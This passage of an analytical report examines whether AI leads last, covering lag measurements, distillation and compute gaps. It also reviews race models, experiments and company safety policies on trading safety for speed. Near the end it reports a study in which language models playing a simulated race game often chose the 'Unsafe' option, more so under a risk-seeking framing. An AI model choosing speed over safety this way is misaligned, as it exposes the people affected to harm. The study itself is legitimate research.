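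yearly change in x = λ₁x + βz

yearly change in z = λ₂z + ρx

The growth parameters are λ₁ and λ₂. The strength of learning from use is β, and ρ measures how much better technology increases use. If both growth parameters are negative, the gaps still widen when

βρ > λ₁λ₂

Suppose each gap would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, and both are now 1. If β and ρ are 0.1, each gap loses 0.2 and gains 0.1 from the other, so both shrink. If β and ρ are 0.3, each loses 0.2 and gains 0.3, so both grow by 10 percent a year. Know-how spreads equally fast in both cases, but in the second, the leader learns from using its technology faster than the follower catches up.

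If λ₁ is positive, the lead grows whatever the values of β and ρ. A hardware shortage slows this growth by limiting how much AI the leader can use, but does not stop it. If λ₁ is negative, a shortage can stop the lead from growing. But the leader may also use its higher income to buy more hardware, and then the shortage mainly holds back the follower. If technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

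Sytsma simulated 20 years of competition 4,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Depending on these settings, the two sides converged in 20 to 24 percent of runs and reached a hundredfold gap in income in 39 to 62 percent. A hundredfold gap after 20 years means that the leader's economy grew about 26 percentage points faster each year. In the remaining runs, the two sides moved apart slowly, and the leader's income was on average about 30 percent higher at the end.

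A longer head start mostly made growing leads larger and seldom turned a shrinking lead into a growing one. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, but the share that converged stayed at about 20 percent.

In 96 percent of the runs with a hundredfold gap, the technology gap fed itself, meaning that λ₁ was positive. That percentage depends heavily on how Sytsma chose the parameters. The simulation drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, would have had a positive value. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the others. A self-feeding technology gap therefore matters a great deal in the model, but the overall shares reflect the sampled range and are not forecasts.

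Both ends of the range are open to question. For the upper end, Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research could make software progress several times as fast, and assumed that a quarter of the extra speed would be unavailable to the follower. But in the gap equation, a fixed speed advantage makes the lead larger without making it grow indefinitely. λ₁ is positive only if each increase in the lead makes the leader faster.

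The lower end of Sytsma's range, −0.30 a year, is based partly on how quickly research becomes obsolete and may understate diffusion. At that rate, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve by itself. Diffusion that closes 12.5 percent of a gap each month works about five times as fast. The comparison is loose, because Sytsma's parameter covers the technology of a whole economy rather than the capability of AI models. Still, if AI know-how continues to spread between developers at anything like 12.5 percent a month, Sytsma's range includes too many lasting leads.

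### Can a follower stop a growing lead?

Sytsma also tested what a follower could achieve by acting late. In repeats of the runs that had ended with a hundredfold gap, the follower intervened as soon as the leader's income was five times its own. It could try denial, which restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed the building of infrastructure, or containment, which used technical standards and purchasing rules to limit where the leader's AI was used. The table shows how often each response prevented the hundredfold gap within the 20 years.

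| Response | Technology gap feeds itself | Technology gap does not feed itself |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak to strong | less than 1% | 10–19% |

Denial works well when the lead depends on reinvesting income in hardware, because it breaks the link between the two. When the technology gap is self-reinforcing, the same measures leave the main cause in place, and even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by only a little over a year on average. Acting earlier helps somewhat, and strong denial prevented about a quarter of these gaps when the follower applied it at the earliest point tested.

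The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs, so its percentages are less reliable. The model also leaves out accidents and alliances, and it assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. In practice, a follower can restrict the leader's supplies only if it controls something the leader needs, but in AI the country restricting advanced chips is the leader, the United States.

### Lags in AI

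No AI company has recently kept the lead for long. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's capability index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically stayed on top for about seven weeks. The leaders were all American companies, and Chinese developers and developers of open-weight models remained behind them.

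Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and identified the last date on which the frontier was not significantly better. The average rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the one it is catching. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

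Open models were 8 points behind the frontier in early 2026. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap represents almost seven months of progress. The same test results can therefore support estimates of a four-, six- or seven-month lag.

Companies release models in jumps, which makes a lag harder to measure. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit smooth lines to both sides' results, since comparing a follower with the next model above or below it makes the lag too long or too short. The engineer Sebastian Raschka instead measures each open model's lag on the day its developer publishes the weights. This captures the lag at its smallest, because it then grows as time passes. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that by this measure DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and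 Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind at its release and 93 days behind by 3 December.

Open models lag further behind on tests that developers cannot see in advance. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro likewise showed a longer lag than DeepSeek's own. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models work harder at raising their scores on public benchmarks. To counter this, Artificial Analysis rebuilt its widely used index in November 2026 so that developers can't train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Private tests can understate open models' abilities, though. Testers often run the models through outside hosting companies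 to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower the score.

Open models have been catching up with frontier models in cybersecurity, where a small lag leaves defenders little time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 separate tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, the lag was about seven months, but that figure comes from fewer tests.

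### How close did Kimi K3 come?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Until then, American companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 went straight to first place in a ranking of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) based on human votes. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports scores of 1,679 points for K3 and 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the ranking's chess-style scale, a 48-point lead means winning about 57 percent of direct comparisons. But K3 was far behind on the hardest expert-level mathematics problems.

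Kimi K3 was also behind in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China trailed by six to 12 months in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* took K3 as a sign of how quickly such a lead can shrink. The release did narrow the gap in some skills, but it didn't disprove Amodei's estimate for cyber.

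In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six. That was fewer months than before, but thezvi added that "the months are denser now". Epoch AI's figures support this: models without step-by-step reasoning improved by about 6 points a year, while the frontier has gained 14 a year since reasoning models appeared. A four-month lag equals 2 points at the slower rate and nearly 5 at the faster one.

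### A tenfold difference in computing power

Followers in AI have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles its speed, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would work at about 32 percent of its speed. To stay six months behind, the follower would have to close about 11 percent of the gap each month through diffusion. Diffusion would then supply about two-thirds of its progress.

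Epoch AI considers three ways to make up for a shortage of chips: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Only the first could take a follower past the frontier. A shortage pushes developers to economise, and DeepSeek has invented several efficient techniques. But testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and the richest companies can pay more for researchers. Many of the most important inventions, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of computing power and money.

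Copying is quick once a leader has shown that something works. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need about three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Leaders can also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

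Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that these methods together probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. The shortage had not changed much, which would explain why the lag in capability had stayed fairly steady. It could grow over the next two or three years as American companies build huge data centres and export controls limit Chinese purchases. Later, China may produce more of its own chips. Kimi K3 appeared three months after that assessment, and K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag makes the follower's position look stronger than Epoch AI expected, at least on public tests.

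### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer puts many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The answers contain some of what the strong model learned during its expensive training, so the second developer can reach a similar level with less computing power. (Researchers also use the word in a narrower technical sense.)

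Distillation transfers some skills better than others. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its R1 model, which scored 97 percent on a mathematics test and 72 percent on a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 and 62 percent. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science. From this and a few other cases, Epoch AI estimated that distillation might let a developer match a model's general abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

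The dispute is about how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distilling American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that less than a week after K3's release, the White House stepped up its accusations of illicit distillation and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. More than 200 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, then signed a letter against restricting open models, but their opposition to restrictions doesn't settle how the Chinese models were trained.

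Kimi K3's uneven results are one reason to suspect distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the weak cyber scores, and thezvi called the model "somewhat distilled". A model trained on another model's answers could do well on common tasks and worse on long, unusual ones. But K3 would show a similar pattern if its developer had concentrated on coding or public benchmarks.

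The timing suggests that distillation only partly explains K3's performance. Fable 5 came out in June and K3 in mid-July, so Moonshot had little time to train on Fable 5's answers and would have had to rely mostly on older models. K3 also beat Fable 5 in front-end coding, which would be hard to achieve through imitation alone. Epoch AI notes that strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own large-scale trial and error, so a follower still has to build its own systems for that training.

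If a follower gets most of its progress from distillation, it resembles the case in the last row of the catch-up table, and a leader that blocked distillation could pull well ahead within a year. If distillation contributes little, blocking it would hardly change the lag. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which is true. The leader has some control either way, because followers can only distil a model they can use.

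### Unreleased models

Public tests compare released models, and companies don't always release their best ones. Suppose the leader keeps a finished model internal for three months, while the follower releases its model immediately. If the follower releases a matching model four months after the leader's release, the public lag is four months but the real lag is seven. Epoch AI names unreleased models as one reason its estimate may be too low.

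Followers can also hold models back, so the error in the public lag depends on the difference between the leader's delay and the follower's. If both wait three months, the public lag is correct. Moonshot made K3 available on 16 July but planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so dating K3 by its weights adds as many as 11 days to its lag. Leaders probably wait longer on average, since a follower with an open model has more to gain from showing quickly that it has caught up.

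The underestimate could grow without outsiders noticing. If the leaders began to withhold their best models for a year, released models would advance more slowly for a time and the followers would appear to be catching up. But the real gap might be widening, because the followers would also have lost access to the newest models.

### Would automated research make a lead permanent?

The most common argument that a lead in AI could last is that the leader can use its better models to build the next ones sooner. Sytsma's model represents this case with a positive λ₁.

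A lead can become more important without growing in months, because the gap in capability can widen. In Gan's scenario, a leader takes 18 months to go from 0 to 1 on a capability index, where 0 is AI that automates machine-learning engineering and 1 is AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Most of the progress comes near the end. A competitor following the same path six months later would be about 0.10 behind when the leader was six months in, and about 0.71 behind when the leader finished. It would still finish six months after the leader, unless the leader used its advantage to stop it.

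For the lag in months to grow as well, the leader must gain more from automation than the follower. Epoch AI thinks this is possible because companies with more computing power can run more copies of the best models as researchers. The capability gap could then widen even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

A common argument against a growing lead is that a fast follower can use the leader's own products. Suppose the leader uses each model to build the next, and sells access to the third. A follower can buy that access and use it to develop a fourth, without having paid for the first two. If this works, automation makes catching up cheaper, because each new model the leader sells gives its rivals a better research tool.

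The leader can respond by selling a weaker or more specialised model and keeping the best one for its own research. It can also limit how much each customer may use, or forbid customers to develop competing models, although the dispute over distillation suggests that such rules are hard to enforce. A follower with access to the same model but a tenth of the leader's computing power could run about a tenth as many AI researchers. It might match the leader's current model and still take longer to build the next one.

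Theft would weaken the leader's position more than sales do. A thief who copied the weights of an internal model would immediately have the leader's best research tool and could use it as much as their own computing power allowed. A leader that relies on secrecy therefore has to protect a few large files for as long as it wants the lead to last.

The evidence so far does not show that automation makes leads permanent. AI took over a growing share of the leaders' programming during 2025 and 2026, yet open models stayed within a few months of the leaders on Epoch AI's index and narrowed the gap in cybersecurity. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that AI's benefits for research were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected this to change within a few years. Followers have also been using AI in their own research. The argument that fast followers can keep up fits the record so far, but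 the leaders were selling models close to their best during that period, and the record would be a poor guide to what would happen if they stopped.

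## Does closer competition make accidents more likely?

Closer competition makes accidents more likely when safety work takes time, first place is worth much more than second, and competitors don't suffer all the harm their accidents cause. Formal models broadly agree on this, but they disagree about whether accidents are more likely when rivals are level or when one is slightly behind. Studies of scientists and experiments with volunteers suggest that people take less care when they fear losing to a rival. The evidence on catastrophes is much weaker because they are so rare.

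### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

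A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

The range of skill among teams, *m*, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If *m* is 1, the least skilled team can tie with a completely safe team of the highest skill by taking no precautions. If *m* is 10, skill usually decides the race.

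Suppose that teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount changes two things:

- Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *m*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The gain is therefore *se*/*m* for each unit of safety it gives up.
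- Its own AI becomes less likely to work. This costs the team something only if it wins, so the loss is 1/*n* for each unit.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = m / (ne)

If the formula gives more than 1, they take every precaution.

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, safety is 0.625 for two teams and 0.25 for five, so the chance of disaster doubles from 37.5 to 75 percent. A small cut in safety improves a team's odds by the same amount in both races. But with five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Lower enmity helps. At *e* = 0.4, two teams would take every precaution and five would choose a safety of 0.5. (The percentages depend on the model's arbitrary scale and are not estimates of real risk.)

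### How a lead makes caution affordable

Now suppose that all the teams know each other's ability. The most able team always wins, but how careful it can be depends on its lead *L* over the second team.

The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than *L* below the leader's. Its AI would then work with probability just under *s* − *L*, where *s* is the leader's safety. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It is just willing to concede when these are equal:

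s − L = s(1 − e), so s = L / e

With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.1. Its expected payoff would then be 0.1, no more than it gets from letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by lowering its safety enough to overtake.

Armstrong and colleagues did not model the spread of know-how, but their formula can be applied to it. If leaked know-how halved the lead from 0.4 to 0.2, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. A lead of 0.8 or more would allow complete safety.

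Only the gap between the top two teams matters, so distant followers add no risk. A larger field is still more dangerous on average because its two best teams tend to be closer together. With *m* = 1, the average gap is 0.33 for two teams and 0.17 for five.

The model may make leaders look too careful because it assumes that a leader sure of winning can use its lead only for safety. A company might prefer to release products earlier and win more customers.

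### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own ability. The table shows the chance of disaster in all three situations when enmity is 0.8.

| What each team knows | Two teams, m = 1 | Five teams, m = 1 | Two teams, m = 10 | Five teams, m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's ability | 37.5% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 63% | 80% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
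| Every team's ability | 59% | 79% | 7.8% | 18% |

In this model, a race is always safest when teams know no one's ability, not even their own. Teams that know only their own ability cut corners on safety if they are weak. When skill matters a lot, adding teams then makes the race safer, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If teams know everyone's ability, they cut corners when the race is close, however able they are, and adding teams makes a close race more likely.

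Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, were more favourable to openness. They modelled states developing a dangerous military technology. When states learn each other's abilities, those with very different abilities compete less, while closely matched states drastically reduce safety to win. On balance, public information is less risky than private information unless a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

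In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score always wins, so the race is as decisive as possible. This may explain why public information looks so dangerous in the right-hand columns. If so, publishing accurate comparisons of AI models should be safer in a market where several companies can profit than in a contest for a decisive weapon.

### Followers with little to lose

Accidents are not always most likely when rivals are evenly matched. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states whose knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a powerful version of the technology that is more likely to win, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster harms both states.

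A simplified example shows why a follower might gamble. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing to a hostile rival −100 and a disaster −200. A careful approach never causes a disaster, while a hasty one causes a disaster 20 percent of the time but improves the odds of winning if no disaster occurs.

| Position | Chance of winning with care | Chance of winning with haste, if no disaster occurs | Average payoff with care | Average payoff with haste |
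|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 70% | 0 | −8 |
| Slightly behind | 10% | 30% | −80 | −72 |
| Far behind | 0% | 5% | −100 | −112 |

Only a competitor that is slightly behind gains from rushing. It expects to lose otherwise, so a disaster would harm it less than it would harm a competitor that is level with its rival, and rushing gives it a real chance of winning. A competitor that is far behind would probably lose even if it rushed.

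In such cases, the shared risk falls when the follower catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners slightly behind have the most reason to take a forbidden short cut. A follower that takes risks may also push the leader to take more.

This result depends on hostility. If losing did the follower in the example no harm, its expected payoff would be 10 from care and −16 from haste, so it would be careful. Stafford and colleagues suggest that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might. In their model, greater hostility never reduces risk. If hostility is only moderate, or the follower is far behind, risk rises when the follower catches up, as it does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

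AI may involve both kinds of race. The leading American companies are often nearly level, while the best Chinese developers have trailed them by several months, and the two countries are tense political rivals. If diffusion brought the Chinese developers level, they could have less reason to gamble on catching up, but the closer race could give both sides more reason to gamble on winning. We can't use the models to work out which effect would be larger without a measure of how much each side fears losing.

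Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster in Stafford and colleagues' model, through an effect they call risk compensation. Suppose a state uses a weak version of a technology, with a 2 percent chance of disaster, because a more powerful version has a 20 percent chance. If research reduces the powerful version's risk to 8 percent, the state switches to it, and the overall risk rises from 2 to 8 percent. If further research reduces that risk to 1 percent, the state is safer than it was at the start.

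Nuclear history shows that states knowingly accept shared risks to get ahead. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were wrong, but some physicists still worried about it until the first test in 1945. The United States had pressed ahead partly because it feared a German bomb. Germany was far behind, so the race was much less close than the Americans believed.

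President Eisenhower authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces invaded. This made a quick response more certain, but Eisenhower knew it also raised the risk of somebody starting a nuclear war by mistake. The case shows a trade-off between military advantage and safety, but it does not show that closer competition with the Soviet Union increased the risk.

### Racing towards a bad outcome

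*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

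When there are enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they do so because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every firm 100, and a 40 percent chance of earning its developer 100. Building it is worth −20 on average, so a firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival is certain to build it anyway, staying out is worth −60, so the firm would rather build it first.

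This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe, ask for regulation and still invest billions of dollars. It doesn't show that they are right about the danger or that they have no other motives.

Giving each firm more computing power or money always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the firms put part of the increase into safety. Once there are so many firms that they race at an expected loss, more resources make catastrophe more likely. Cheaper chips could therefore reduce risk with two firms and increase it with ten, if the critical number lies between two and ten.

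### Letting a rival go first

Sometimes a firm would rather wait and see what happens to its competitor. Choi and colleagues modelled two firms deciding whether to deploy an AI system now or later. A firm that deploys early gets a larger share of the market, but its system may turn out to be unsafe. A firm that waits can run private tests and, if the two systems are similar, learn from its rival's experience.

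Suppose two nearly identical systems are safe with probability 0.8. Deploying now loses a firm 5 on average in the first period, including what it would have to pay if the system caused harm. If the systems are safe, the firms then share profits of 100. If both wait and their tests are reliable, each firm expects to earn 0.8 × 50 = 40.

Suppose that a firm deploying alone would get 70 of the 100. It would expect 0.8 × 70 − 5 = 51, more than the 40 it would expect if both waited, so it goes early. Its rival can expect 24 from waiting or 35 from deploying at the same time, so it goes early too. Both end up with 35 instead of 40. If a firm deploying alone would get only 52, it would expect 36.6, which is less than 40, and both would wait.

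When going first brings only a small advantage, each firm may also hope that the other will take the risk, which economists call free-riding. In the second case, if one firm deploys now, the other expects to earn 38.4 by waiting and learning from it, compared with 35 by deploying too. If private tests are poor, one or both firms may hold back, even when both would earn more by deploying together.

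Whether firms rush or hold back too much depends partly on how dangerous the technology seems. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms tend to rush when the chance that a system is unsafe is low. When that chance is higher, too few firms deploy early, and when it is higher still, none would do so with or without competition. Rushing is also more likely when being first brings a larger advantage and the systems are more alike. In some cases, a firm rushes only because it expects its rival to rush, and both would have waited if each had expected the other to.

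Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system and prevent any further harm. This assumption fits a faulty chatbot better than a model with open weights, which thousands of people may already have copied.

### When care pays

Even under competition, firms often take care over safety because unsafe products cost them money. Askell and colleagues explain that customers avoid products they know to be dangerous, courts award damages and regulators can impose fines. Many people at technology companies also care about the effects of their products, and a firm that expects to be in business for decades has good reason to protect its reputation.

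Medicines show how these incentives can work. A drug company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it on the basis of clinical trials, so skipping a required trial doesn't get the company to market ahead of its rivals. Each of the many competing ACE inhibitors, for example, had to go through its own trials.

Mistakes can also be expensive. Merck introduced the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, a few months after the similar drug Celebrex. It withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. Regulation had not prevented the harm, but the settlement gave other companies a strong reason to look for such risks earlier.

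Askell and colleagues think these incentives are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't choose a safer one or pay more for it. Some of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers.

Liability works less well when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion runs a 1 percent risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Medicines seldom raise this problem because regulators limit a drug's use until trials have shown its effects, and most harms stay small enough for a large company to pay for.

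However, a company may not need to pay for all the harm it causes. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm without competitors chooses the right timing if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. For example, if the firm earns 20 from a safe system and its customers gain 40, it should bear a third of the damage from an unsafe one. If it bore all the damage, it would be too cautious. With competitors, even this division may not be enough, because the advantage of going first still encourages each firm to hurry.

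Close competition is therefore less dangerous where every competitor must pass the same checks. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most such checks in AI were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of them legal requirements.

### Scientists in a hurry

The best large-scale evidence that competition reduces care comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when teams worked on each protein and includes objective quality scores based on how well their model of its shape fits the experimental data.

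Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein was likely to seem to scientists before starting work on it, using facts such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished work on the higher-ranked proteins more than two months faster, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

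Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of promising proteins were of lower quality because those proteins are harder to study. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the result. They also looked at government-funded structural-genomics groups, whose job was to cover a wide range of proteins. These groups had less reason to worry about publishing first, since only about 20 percent of their structures ever appeared in journals, compared with over 80 percent for other teams. The quality of their structures fell less as a protein's importance rose, which suggests that competition explains part of the drop among other teams.

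Hill and Stein also ran an experiment in which they told scientists in several fields to imagine randomly assigned levels of competition. Scientists who imagined more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together, these tests are good evidence that the threat of a rival caused some of the haste.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by studying the same proteins again. Repeating a typical study cost about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimated the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Careless work on a protein structure is therefore wasteful but can be repaired. The same loss of care would matter far more in a technology whose first serious failure couldn't be undone.

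### Playing a race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied the same trade-off in an online game. They analysed data from 338 people in 172 pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the opponent did.

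From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or both received 50 if they were tied. A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The risk rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

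The game rewards a player for being slightly less careful than the opponent. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. If one chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright with a 10 percent risk of a setback and earns about 99 on average. But if both always choose Unsafe, they earn about 7 each.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance. They expected a higher maximum risk to make players more careful, but players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. They also expected a separate test of players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but it didn't.

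The other findings come from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. When players were level and had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is less clear, and the study's title overstates the results. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were higher with each step ahead.

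Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show what people would have done without one. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the disasters in the race models harm everyone. The results are better evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors than that competition causes it.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

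The models didn't all respond to falling behind in the same way. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading and 33 percent when it was last. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last. Adding players didn't consistently make the models more or less careful.

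It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. Similar mistakes may partly explain the other models' choices. These results are weak evidence about companies, and they don't support the idea that all intelligent players will react to a race in the same way.

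### Safety promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' own policies show more directly how they respond to competitors. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. At first, competition spread the idea. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since done the same. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have reasons to match each other's safeguards.

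The promises always depended partly on what rivals did. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended this exception to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

OpenAI added a similar exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework bars the company from releasing a model with dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that this would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025)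 reported criticism of the clause, which makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on how its least careful rival behaves.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. The company argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor cites an Anthropic executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic changed the policy in anticipation, acknowledging that the situation had not yet arisen.

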